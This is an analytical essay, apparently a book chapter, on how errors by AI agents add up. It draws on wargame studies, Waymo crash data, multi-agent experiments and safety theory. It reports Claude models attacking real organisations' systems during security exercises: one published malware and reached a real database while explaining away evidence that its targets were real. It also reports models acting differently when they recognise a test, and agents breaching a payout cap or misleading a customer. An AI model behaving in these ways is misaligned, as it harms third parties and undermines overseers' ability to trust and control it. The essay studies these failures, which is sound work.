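In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers over 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender through conventional war to a full nuclear exchange, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one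 to represent accidents.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated an attack or threat that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Twelve of the games had a deadline, which affected GPT-5.2 the most. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline.

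Payne points out that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. The game may also explain part of the aggression, because every game had a winner and a player with nothing else at stake has little reason to concede.

A much larger study had different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written multiple-choice scenarios, running each prompt five times with the options in random order. In the roughly half of scenarios that concerned escalation, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

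GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Some of the difference arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A 2% chance on each of 16 turns, about the average length of a game, would come to 28% over the whole game, which is still far below 64%. The rest of the difference probably comes from conditions that a single question leaves out, such as an opponent who escalates, a losing position and a time limit. It seems unwise to treat either figure as the model's true willingness to use nuclear weapons.

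Jensen and colleagues also found that the same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some variation is understandable when competent people disagree about a decision, but it would still be a problem if a hospital's chance of getting a valve depended on which run of the model handled the order.

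### Incidents on real systems

The people harmed in all of these studies were imaginary, but during 2026 some Claude models harmed real organisations. Anthropic analysed four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and each attacked real systems.

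Claude Mythos 5 saw many signs that its surroundings were real and explained nearly all of them away. It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and gained access to a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise because its name was similar to the fictional company's. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded it was a replica, and stopped attacking once it realised its mistake. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually kept attacking.

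In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as close to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. By September, it instead attributed the cases to biased reasoning and recklessness. To check whether Mythos 5 could tell real evidence from simulated, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

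Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from two points in the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. When the rerun started just before the model committed to its plan, these signs raised the share of runs in which it remarked that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its actions hardly changed. It abandoned its original route only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative. An instruction to stay within the scope of the task also lost its effect quickly, stopping the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

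These experiments complicate the idea that models recognise harm and then rank it wrongly. The harm ratings in ManagerBench and the verdicts in SameFact came from questions asked separately from the task. Mythos 5 also recognised the evidence when it saw each piece separately, but did so much less often once it was pursuing a plan. The recruiting agent similarly mistook awkward laboratory results for typing errors. In both cases, the goal seems to have affected how the model read the facts as well as how it weighed them. A purchasing agent under pressure might likewise decide that a valve of the same dimensions is "equivalent" to a tested one, and so not recognise that it faces a tradeoff.

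It is uncertain how much this matters for ordinary work. Anthropic had switched off some usual safeguards for the exercises, and considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack anything. It later searched 481 million transcripts, mainly from tests and training, and found no other case as severe. This is reassuring but does not give a failure rate, because the first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for possible signs of internet access. Such behaviour also does not require accidental internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access for a test.

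### What a forced choice can show

A forced choice between fixed options is good for comparisons because researchers can change one fact, sentence or model, hold everything else constant and repeat the question thousands of times. Simhi and colleagues used this method to show that adding a single instruction removed most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's caution. A longer simulation has too many variables to isolate an effect this clearly.

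But a fixed-choice question removes much of the judgement that a real decision needs. The agent doesn't have to notice the conflict, because the question states it, and it can't look for a third option. When Jensen and colleagues reran some of their prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models took it in 40 of 136 answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. For 28 of the 40, at least one expert thought the proposal matched the model's usual answer, so the fixed options captured its general direction fairly well but lost the conditions. In the valve example, the agent might order the substitute now on the condition that it isn't fitted until an engineer has tested it, and that condition might be the most important part of the decision. ManagerBench scored an agent that declined to choose, perhaps to ask a person, as if it had chosen wrongly.

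It is unclear whether forced choices make models look worse or better than they are. ManagerBench may make them look worse because it applies heavy pressure and rules out any compromise. But the format can also make them look better. Chen and colleagues found that all six models were more sensitive to the safety fact, by 8 to 29 percentage points, when an action was presented as a checkpoint decision with no further work to follow than when they continued the task. An agent that passes a test made up of checkpoints may therefore be less sensitive to the same facts in the middle of a job.

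For these reasons, a benchmark's violation rate does not predict the rate in deployment. GPT-5.5 had a 21% violation rate in the study by Li and colleagues, but that would not mean it would mishandle 21 of the purchasing fleet's 100 daily high-stakes tradeoffs if it ran the fleet. Li and colleagues chose scenarios in which a target conflicts with a rule, and they warn against using their rates to estimate incidents in deployment. The company would learn more from replaying each of its own past shortages several times with agents that are free to look for other parts or ask for help.

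Even then, an agent may act differently in a test because it recognizes the test. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The later models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. A purchasing agent that recognizes a test might order a dangerous valve because it knows the hospital doesn't exist, or refuse to order one because it knows it is being graded.

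## How small error rates add up over many decisions

Suppose the purchasing company has replayed enough past shortages to estimate that its agents make errors in 0.1% of high-stakes tradeoffs. Competent people can disagree about such decisions, so a choice counts as an error here only if it causes serious harm and competent buyers would agree it was wrong given the facts available at the time.

A system that makes n decisions and gets a share p of them wrong makes np errors on average. The fleet faces 100 high-stakes tradeoffs a day, so over 250 working days n is 25,000 and the expected number of harmful errors is 25 a year. This holds whether or not the errors are related, because averages add.

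The usual formula for the chance of at least one error assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one decision makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. If each decision goes wrong with probability p, all n decisions go right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a single day, this is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. Over a year, an error is practically certain, since the chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 70 billion.

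The expected number of errors, np, and the chance of at least one error are close when np is small (0.1 and 9.5% for one day) but diverge as np grows. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

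The number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell.

### How much testing a low error rate takes

If the company will accept only a 1% chance of any harmful error in a year, the error rate p must satisfy 1 − (1 − p)^25,000 = 0.01, so p is about 4 in 10 million. That is roughly 2,500 times lower than 0.1%.

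Showing by testing that the error rate is this low would take millions of trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through N independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) and falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So after N error-free trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 4 in 10 million, N is 7.5 million, and the fleet would take 300 years to make that many high-stakes decisions. If one error occurred during testing, the company would need about 11.8 million trials to support the same claim. An error-free run of 1,000 trials, which would be a large test by current standards, shows only that the rate is below 0.3%, which could still mean up to 75 harmful errors a year.

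Simulation could supply 7.5 million trials fairly easily, but replaying 1,000 past shortages 7,500 times each would reveal little about how the system would handle a new one. The results also have to be scored, and a scoring program that wrongly marked one sound decision in a million as harmful would produce seven or eight apparent errors even if the system made none.

### Forecasting the riskiest cases

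A single error rate doesn't show how risk varies between decisions. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every decision carries a 0.1% risk, or that 999 decisions in 1,000 are safe and the agent always fails on the remaining one, perhaps because it involves a recalled part. A test of 100 randomly chosen cases has a 90% chance of including no case of that kind. When decisions carry different risks p1, p2, …, pn, the expected number of errors is their sum, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn), still assuming independence.

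The more queries a model receives, the riskier the riskiest of them is likely to be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to predict how much riskier, using a test too small to contain the worst cases:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. This may take many sampled answers, but for one exact sentence the probabilities the model assigns to each word give p directly.
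2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and work out the share S of queries that score above each one.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect the top scores to lie near such a line.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. This gives the score that about one query in n exceeds, which converts back into a probability.

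For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a risk above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a risk above 1%. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by 1.5, so one query in 10,000 would have a risk above 4.6% and one in 100,000 a risk above 13%. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues checked the method on queries that tried to get Claude models to reveal how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the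 average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands.

A second experiment was closer to the purchasing fleet's situation. Jones and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option was a bad choice, such as seeking power, and tested them with up to 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. It was off by 14 points when no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is the relevant case for a company whose agents have passed their tests.

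All these forecasts assume that deployment brings more queries of the same kinds as the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this can happen when a rare kind of input is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test, so the fitted line reflects only the other inputs. It can also happen when the scores curve away from a straight line. They propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. This is promising, but they trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies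 use as agents.

Risk also varies between repeated answers to the same query. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took its most likely answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. Innocent rewording also changed the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of complying was under one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 paraphrases. A purchasing agent's chance of ordering the untested valve might similarly depend on how a hospital manager words the email.

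Drawing ten thousand samples per query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the copy, and weighted each harmful answer by the original's probability of giving it divided by the copy's. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a company renting a model doesn't have. They tested it on single questions, not on agents.

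In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events in stages, without needing a model's weights. A one-in-10,000 event, for example, can be split into four one-in-ten steps. Each step starts from the most extreme prompts found so far and needs far fewer samples than estimating the full probability at once. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4, produce absurdly long answers. Their prompts are synthetic strings of words, and they caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

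*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with the opposite strength. It replays past conversations with a new model before release, so the inputs are realistic. According to a forum post of the same title, in a study of GPT-5.4 the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half. But Eshra and colleagues point out that replay is less precise when a behaviour is very rare. If the purchasing company replayed past shortages, it would therefore learn least about its very rare errors, which are the ones that matter most.

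### When errors come together

Correlated errors break the independence assumption. Two versions of the fleet can have the same average error rate of 0.1% but different patterns of failure. In one, each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong. In the other, a fault in the parts database makes all 100 of the day's decisions fail on one day in 1,000, and all decisions are sound on every other day.

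| | Scattered errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in a year | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of at least one error in a year | almost 100% | 22% |
| Days with an error, per 1,000 days | about 95 | 1 |
| Errors on such a day | usually 1 | 100 |
| A day with five or more errors | once in about 57,000 years | once in 4 years |

Correlation between errors changes the variance of the daily number of errors but not the average. If ρ is the correlation between errors in any two of a day's n decisions, the variance is np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Raising ρ from 0 to 1 multiplies the variance by n, which is 100 here.

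How much clustering matters depends on how losses grow with the number of errors. If every error does the same damage, the fleet with scattered errors and the fleet with clustered errors do equal damage in the long run. Losses can also grow faster than the number of errors. One hospital with failed ventilators can borrow from its neighbours, but 100 hospitals can't all do so at once. If the loss on any day is the square of the number of errors that day, then over 1,000 days the scattered errors cause a loss of about 110 units on average, and the clustered ones 10,000. In other cases, losses grow more slowly than the number of errors. A hundred wrong orders with one cause may be easier to fix than a hundred with different causes, if the company notices before anything ships.

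Clustered errors are also harder to detect by testing. The clustered fleet has a 47% chance of going three years, or 75,000 decisions, without an error. The rule of three would then put the error rate below 0.004%, which is 25 times lower than the true average. The rule fails here because it assumes independent trials, and the 100 decisions made each day count as only one, so the company has observed 750 trials.

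Real fleets presumably fall somewhere between the two. Jensen and colleagues found that one model often gave different answers to the same prompt, so agents that share a model won't always make the same mistake. A shared outside cause can still affect many agents at once, as when a blackout in San Francisco stranded a number of Waymo's cars. There seems to be no published estimate of ρ for a fleet of AI agents making consequential decisions, and without one a company can't calculate its chance of a very bad day from its average error rate.

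### People make errors too

The agents' 25 harmful errors a year should be compared with the number the company's human buyers would make on the same decisions. If the buyers got 0.3% of those decisions wrong, they would make 75 errors, and handing the work to the agents would prevent 50. Requiring the agents to have at most a 1% yearly chance of any error would then leave the work with the buyers, even though they would make more errors.

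Driving has the best data for such a comparison. In September 2026, Waymo updated its crash record to cover about 270 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas through the end of June. It counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police.

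Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% lower, with about 3 where average drivers would have had 58. Because there were so few of these crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

Independent work from IIHS, a US road safety institute, supports the general finding. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers reviewed the crash reports by hand and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall and 81% lower for injury crashes. The overall rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. TechSpot's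 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

These figures compare Waymo with the average driver, including drunk and drowsy ones, and a sober professional would be harder to beat. Newer cars explain little of the gap, since Waymo cites an insurance study in which its injury claims were 92% lower than those of all drivers and 90% lower than those of people in recent models. The comparison leaves out freeways and includes almost no snow. Waymo also gives no separate figure for deaths, because 270 million miles aren't enough to establish one.

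The purchasing company would find it much harder than Waymo to compare its agents' error rate with that of humans. Crashes are easy to recognise and police have counted them for decades, but hardly any company knows how often its buyers choose the wrong valve. The company could have outside experts score a sample of past decisions without knowing whether a buyer or an agent made each one, though measuring an error rate near 0.1% would require a sample of many thousands.

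Comparing average error rates may also not be enough. Fifty buyers who trained in different places and phone different suppliers are less likely than the agents to make the same mistake on the same morning, although they too can rely on one faulty catalogue. If the buyers make scattered errors at a rate of 0.3% and the agents make clustered errors at 0.1%, the agents make a third as many errors. But if daily losses grow with the square of the number of errors, the agents do about 26 times as much damage.

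### Small errors as a warning of large ones

Most small errors stay small, so a steady run of them is not necessarily a sign that a catastrophe is coming. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars were worth reporting to the police.

The ratio of minor to severe errors isn't fixed either. Waymo's figures imply about 18 injury crashes for every serious one among human drivers, and about 60 for its own cars. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes, but there were three. Three crashes are too few to establish a new ratio, but the example shows that borrowing one is unreliable.

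The number of errors in the purchasing fleet is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, whether the errors are scattered or clustered. If five failures on one day were enough to exhaust a region's spare ventilators, the fleet with scattered errors would run out only about once in 57,000 years, even though it makes 25 harmful errors every year, because those errors almost never fall on the same day. The fleet with clustered errors would run out about once in four years, usually with no earlier errors on its record.

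Small errors are more informative when they share a cause with large ones. An agent that treats any part with the right dimensions as equivalent may substitute trolley wheels for months before it substitutes a ventilator valve. Regulators seem to reason this way. In November 2026, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway trips after its cars repeatedly entered restricted areas, including a construction zone. The state called this an "imminent hazard", even though the company's crash rate on ordinary streets was far below the human average. A log of why each small error happened would be more useful to the purchasing company than a count of them.

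## How separately permitted decisions combine into large failures

Decisions that are each within the rules can cause harm together, and counting wrong decisions misses that harm. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe an experiment in which AI agents caused such harm in a simulated customer service department. One customer contacts the department five times in a quarter and reaches a different agent each time. Each agent may pay the customer once, up to $20, without approval, and a sixth agent, in finance, reviews larger requests. Company policy caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforces the cap.

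The agents exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those they did so through several payments that were each within the $20 limit. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had already brought the total to $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10. The service recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid another $15, bringing it to $65.

In 33 of the 48 runs, the agent whose payment crossed the cap could see how much the customer had already received. But the cap was in an employee handbook that agents had to search for, and only 6 of those 33 agents had done so. Only one mentioned the cap. So most of them probably knew the total but not the cap.

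The agents also had incentives not to check the payment history. A payment above $10 to $15 raised the agent's customer satisfaction score, and checking took six simulated minutes when most tickets were due within six to ten. Ma and colleagues compared mild pressure with strong pressure, which added warnings from managers and a dashboard showing the consequences of missed targets. Combined breaches occurred in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure, an increase with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 30 percentage points. Under strong pressure, the average payout also rose from about $63 to $72, and agents checked the history less often. The mild condition kept the satisfaction scores and time limits, so the experiment doesn't show what the agents would do without them.

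The customer was also unusually difficult. Ma and colleagues had a language model play someone who seeks compensation from one agent after another and hides the earlier payouts. A filter also blocked messages between agents about past compensation. Most real customers are less determined, so the 78% breach rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. The rate varied widely between models, from 2 of 6 runs for two versions of GPT-5.6 to all 6 runs for five other models. The experiment does show that a limit on each payment does not limit the total. When Ma and colleagues repaired the workflow, the total stayed within $40 in all 20 new runs, which suggests the main problem was a missing control.

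The purchasing fleet could fail in a similar way. Suppose each of its 50 agents buys for a different hospital, each hospital uses 10 valves a week, and an agent may order up to four weeks' supply without approval. A distributor has 1,500 valves, enough to supply all 50 hospitals for three weeks. When news of a factory fire reaches the agents, each orders 40 valves. The distributor can fill 37 orders and half of another, and 12 hospitals get nothing. Each order was sensible for its hospital, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would find no error, and the incident would not add to the fleet's count of 25 harmful errors a year.

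### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984, drawing on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, while a light in the control room made it appear closed. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but together they misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling because their instruments seemed to show too much water in the reactor.

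Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means one event follows another quickly, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely shuts down another. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though they may still be rare.

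The two properties also call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling favours central control and rehearsed responses because there is no time to discuss what to do. But in a complex system, problems arise that nobody at the centre foresaw, so it helps to let the people closest to them improvise. Perrow thought an organisation could not do both.

On this account, safeguards can make things worse because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, engineers had added zirconium plates as a safety measure. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The purchasing company could make a similar mistake by adding an alert for its agents to reorder when the distributor's stock falls below 1,000 valves. An ordinary week's orders might reduce the stock from 1,400 to 900, set off the alert and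 start the rush the company feared.

Another experiment by Ma and colleagues may show the same problem. Six agents handled a customer's request for an 18% discount. A finance manager had personally supported it in a meeting, but the pricing committee had neither received nor approved the request. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misinformed the customer about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. When the customer record included added fields for approval details, misleading emails rose from 9 in 30 runs to 12 in 30, though a difference of three runs could easily be chance. Agents also consulted the approver less often than in any other version. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents may have taken a completed field as a sign that someone had done the review.

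Critics of Perrow object that complexity and coupling are hard to measure in advance, so the theory can explain almost any accident afterwards. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island had more ordinary causes. A relief valve had stuck open at a similar plant 18 months earlier, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island's operators. If Hopkins is right, better communication could have prevented the accident that inspired the theory.

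The objection about measurement also applies to AI agents, but the purchasing fleet's coupling is easier to judge than its complexity. Orders can be reversed for about a day, which is much more slack than a reactor allows. The company loses that slack if nobody sees all 50 orders together until the valves have shipped.

### High-reliability organisations

Unlike Perrow, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. Their cases included US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. Carriers normally have a strict hierarchy, but when flight operations get busy, decisions pass to whoever knows the job best. Even a junior sailor on the flight deck can halt landings. Crew members also watch one another's work, so several people may spot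 the same mistake.

Karl Weick, an organisational theorist who worked with Roberts, added that a strong shared culture lets people act on their own but still do what the centre would want. This would answer Perrow's point about management, because an organisation could decentralise its decisions while keeping its values centralised. But the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its research can't show how many organisations with the same habits had accidents anyway. Carriers also train constantly and have large crews, which most companies would find too expensive.

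The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a long list of near-misses, even though the United States had never had an accidental nuclear war and the case seemed to favour the high-reliability researchers over Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighter aircraft to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights.

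The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar base at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. This safeguard was also a source of danger. In 1968, the bomber, which carried nuclear weapons, crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base and a weapon had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

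Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. The Volk Field case seems to partly support both theories, since an alarm system created the danger and an alert officer with a car ended it. Near-misses alone cannot show whether a system is fragile or good at recovering.

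For AI agents, the high-reliability research mainly offers a list of habits to look for, and the early results are poor. In a third experiment, Ma and colleagues had an employee's assistant agent request information from a specialist agent with access to confidential records. The specialist could send a question back, and the reply would have included what the employee was allowed to see. In 90 runs, no specialist asked about the employee's permissions, and restricted information reached the employee in 70. The tool's description did not mention permissions, so a clearer one might have helped, though a good colleague would probably have asked who the information was for even without it.

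### Drift towards the safety boundary

Perrow's theory takes a system's design as given and explains how it fails. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described in 1997 how a system that starts out safe can become unsafe through ordinary work. He pictured an organisation as moving inside three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers push it away from the first by cutting costs, and workers push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the third.

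People notice the first two boundaries because they see the accounts and feel the workload, but the safety boundary is usually invisible until someone crosses it. Backup defences can help hide it, because breaking one rule has no visible effect while the other defences hold. Rasmussen's examples included the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the schedule and passenger numbers had each reduced the safety margin, until an ordinary lapse by one crew member was enough to cause the disaster.

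Suppose the purchasing company asks its agents to save money on storage, and they cut every hospital's reserve of valves by 5% each quarter. A reserve of 10 days falls to 9.5, then to about 9, and no hospital runs short. After ten cuts it is just under six days. If an emergency delivery takes six days, the reserve no longer covers a cancelled order, even though each cut looked much like the one before and the absence of shortages seemed to justify it.

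Rasmussen was describing people. Agents do not get tired or look for an easier shift, but they can face similar pressures. In the compensation experiment, checking the history used time that counted against the agent, and agents checked less often under strong pressure. Ling and colleagues' agents broke a portfolio limit once their target became unreachable, but that failure is more abrupt than drift. None of these experiments followed a fleet long enough to show whether small, permitted changes accumulate over months. A company can look for drift by tracking the margin, here the number of days in reserve, instead of waiting for a shortage.

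### How errors spread between agents

Drift and combined payments can cause failures without anyone making a mistake, but agents that pass work to one another can also pass on mistakes. If n agents work on separate parts of a job and any one error spoils the result, the chance of failure grows with n, just as it does with the number of decisions. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) observes that, if the errors are independent, the chance of failure is at most n times that of a single agent. With five agents that each go wrong 1% of the time, it is 4.9%. If a central agent checks everyone's work and catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d) times the single-agent rate. A checker that catches 80% of errors would bring the failure rate in this example back to about 1%.

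In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared how different arrangements of agents perform, running 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement with equal computing budgets. The tasks included financial analysis, web research and software repair. In the independent arrangement, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results.

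Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised ones 4.4-fold. These figures estimate how much extra computation results from coordination failures. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent already failed 53% of the tasks, compared with 63% for independent agents and 54% for centralised ones. Kim and colleagues also found that the amplification factor did not help predict performance once they had accounted for other features of the arrangement. Central checking seems to have helped, but by much less than the amplification figures suggest.

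The type of task made a much bigger difference. Compared with a single agent, central coordination raised the average score by 81% in financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at the same time. It lowered the score by 50% in a planning game, where each step depended on the last. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but tasks whose steps must happen in order will presumably still be hard to divide.

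More connections also led to more failures, as Perrow would expect. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents caused no errors when the agents worked independently, without communicating. They caused errors in 1.8% of cases under central coordination, 3.2% when agents debated one another directly, and 12.4% in a hybrid arrangement with both a coordinator and direct contact.

A central agent can spread errors as well as catch them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) simulated how a false claim spreads through a group of agents and compared the results with real runs. The claim quickly reached most of the group when the agents were highly connected or communicated through a hub, and spread more slowly when communication was decentralised. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results if their coordinator checked the messages it received and the hub mostly passed messages on. In the purchasing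 company, a central agent could prevent the rush for valves by reviewing orders, or start it by forwarding every supplier rumour to all 50 agents.

False information seems to be more dangerous when agents share it than when only one agent receives it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave false information either to one agent in a group or to every agent that received the shared input. They tested six arrangements and three sizes of Qwen, a family of open models. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the false information and 16 to 27 points when all did. The largest model started out the most accurate but still lost 21 to 33 points when the false information was shared. The comparison isn't entirely even, because showing an error to every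 agent is a bigger intervention than showing it to one, but a fault in a common parts database would also reach every agent that used it.

Errors don't always grow as they pass along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had models revise one another's answers in 500 chains and scored how much of each answer lacked factual support. In chains of three agents, this score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed unsupported claims but also lost some correct information. These agents were all revising the same answer, whereas in a purchasing workflow, one agent may place an order before the next can object.

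### From large failures to catastrophe

Such failures might grow into catastrophes, such as a shortage that shuts down intensive care across a region. Two philosophers make the same argument about existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. The philosopher Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they cross critical thresholds.

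Harm accumulates only when it arrives faster than people can repair it. Suppose the staff of a hospital network can resolve ten supply problems a week. If the network's purchasing agents cause six a week, staff can resolve them all, and no backlog forms even over many years. If a cyberattack then causes seven more each week, three go unresolved each week, and after ten weeks the backlog is 30. Staff could have handled either source alone. The backlog may also exhaust the staff, who then resolve fewer than ten problems a week, so it grows faster.

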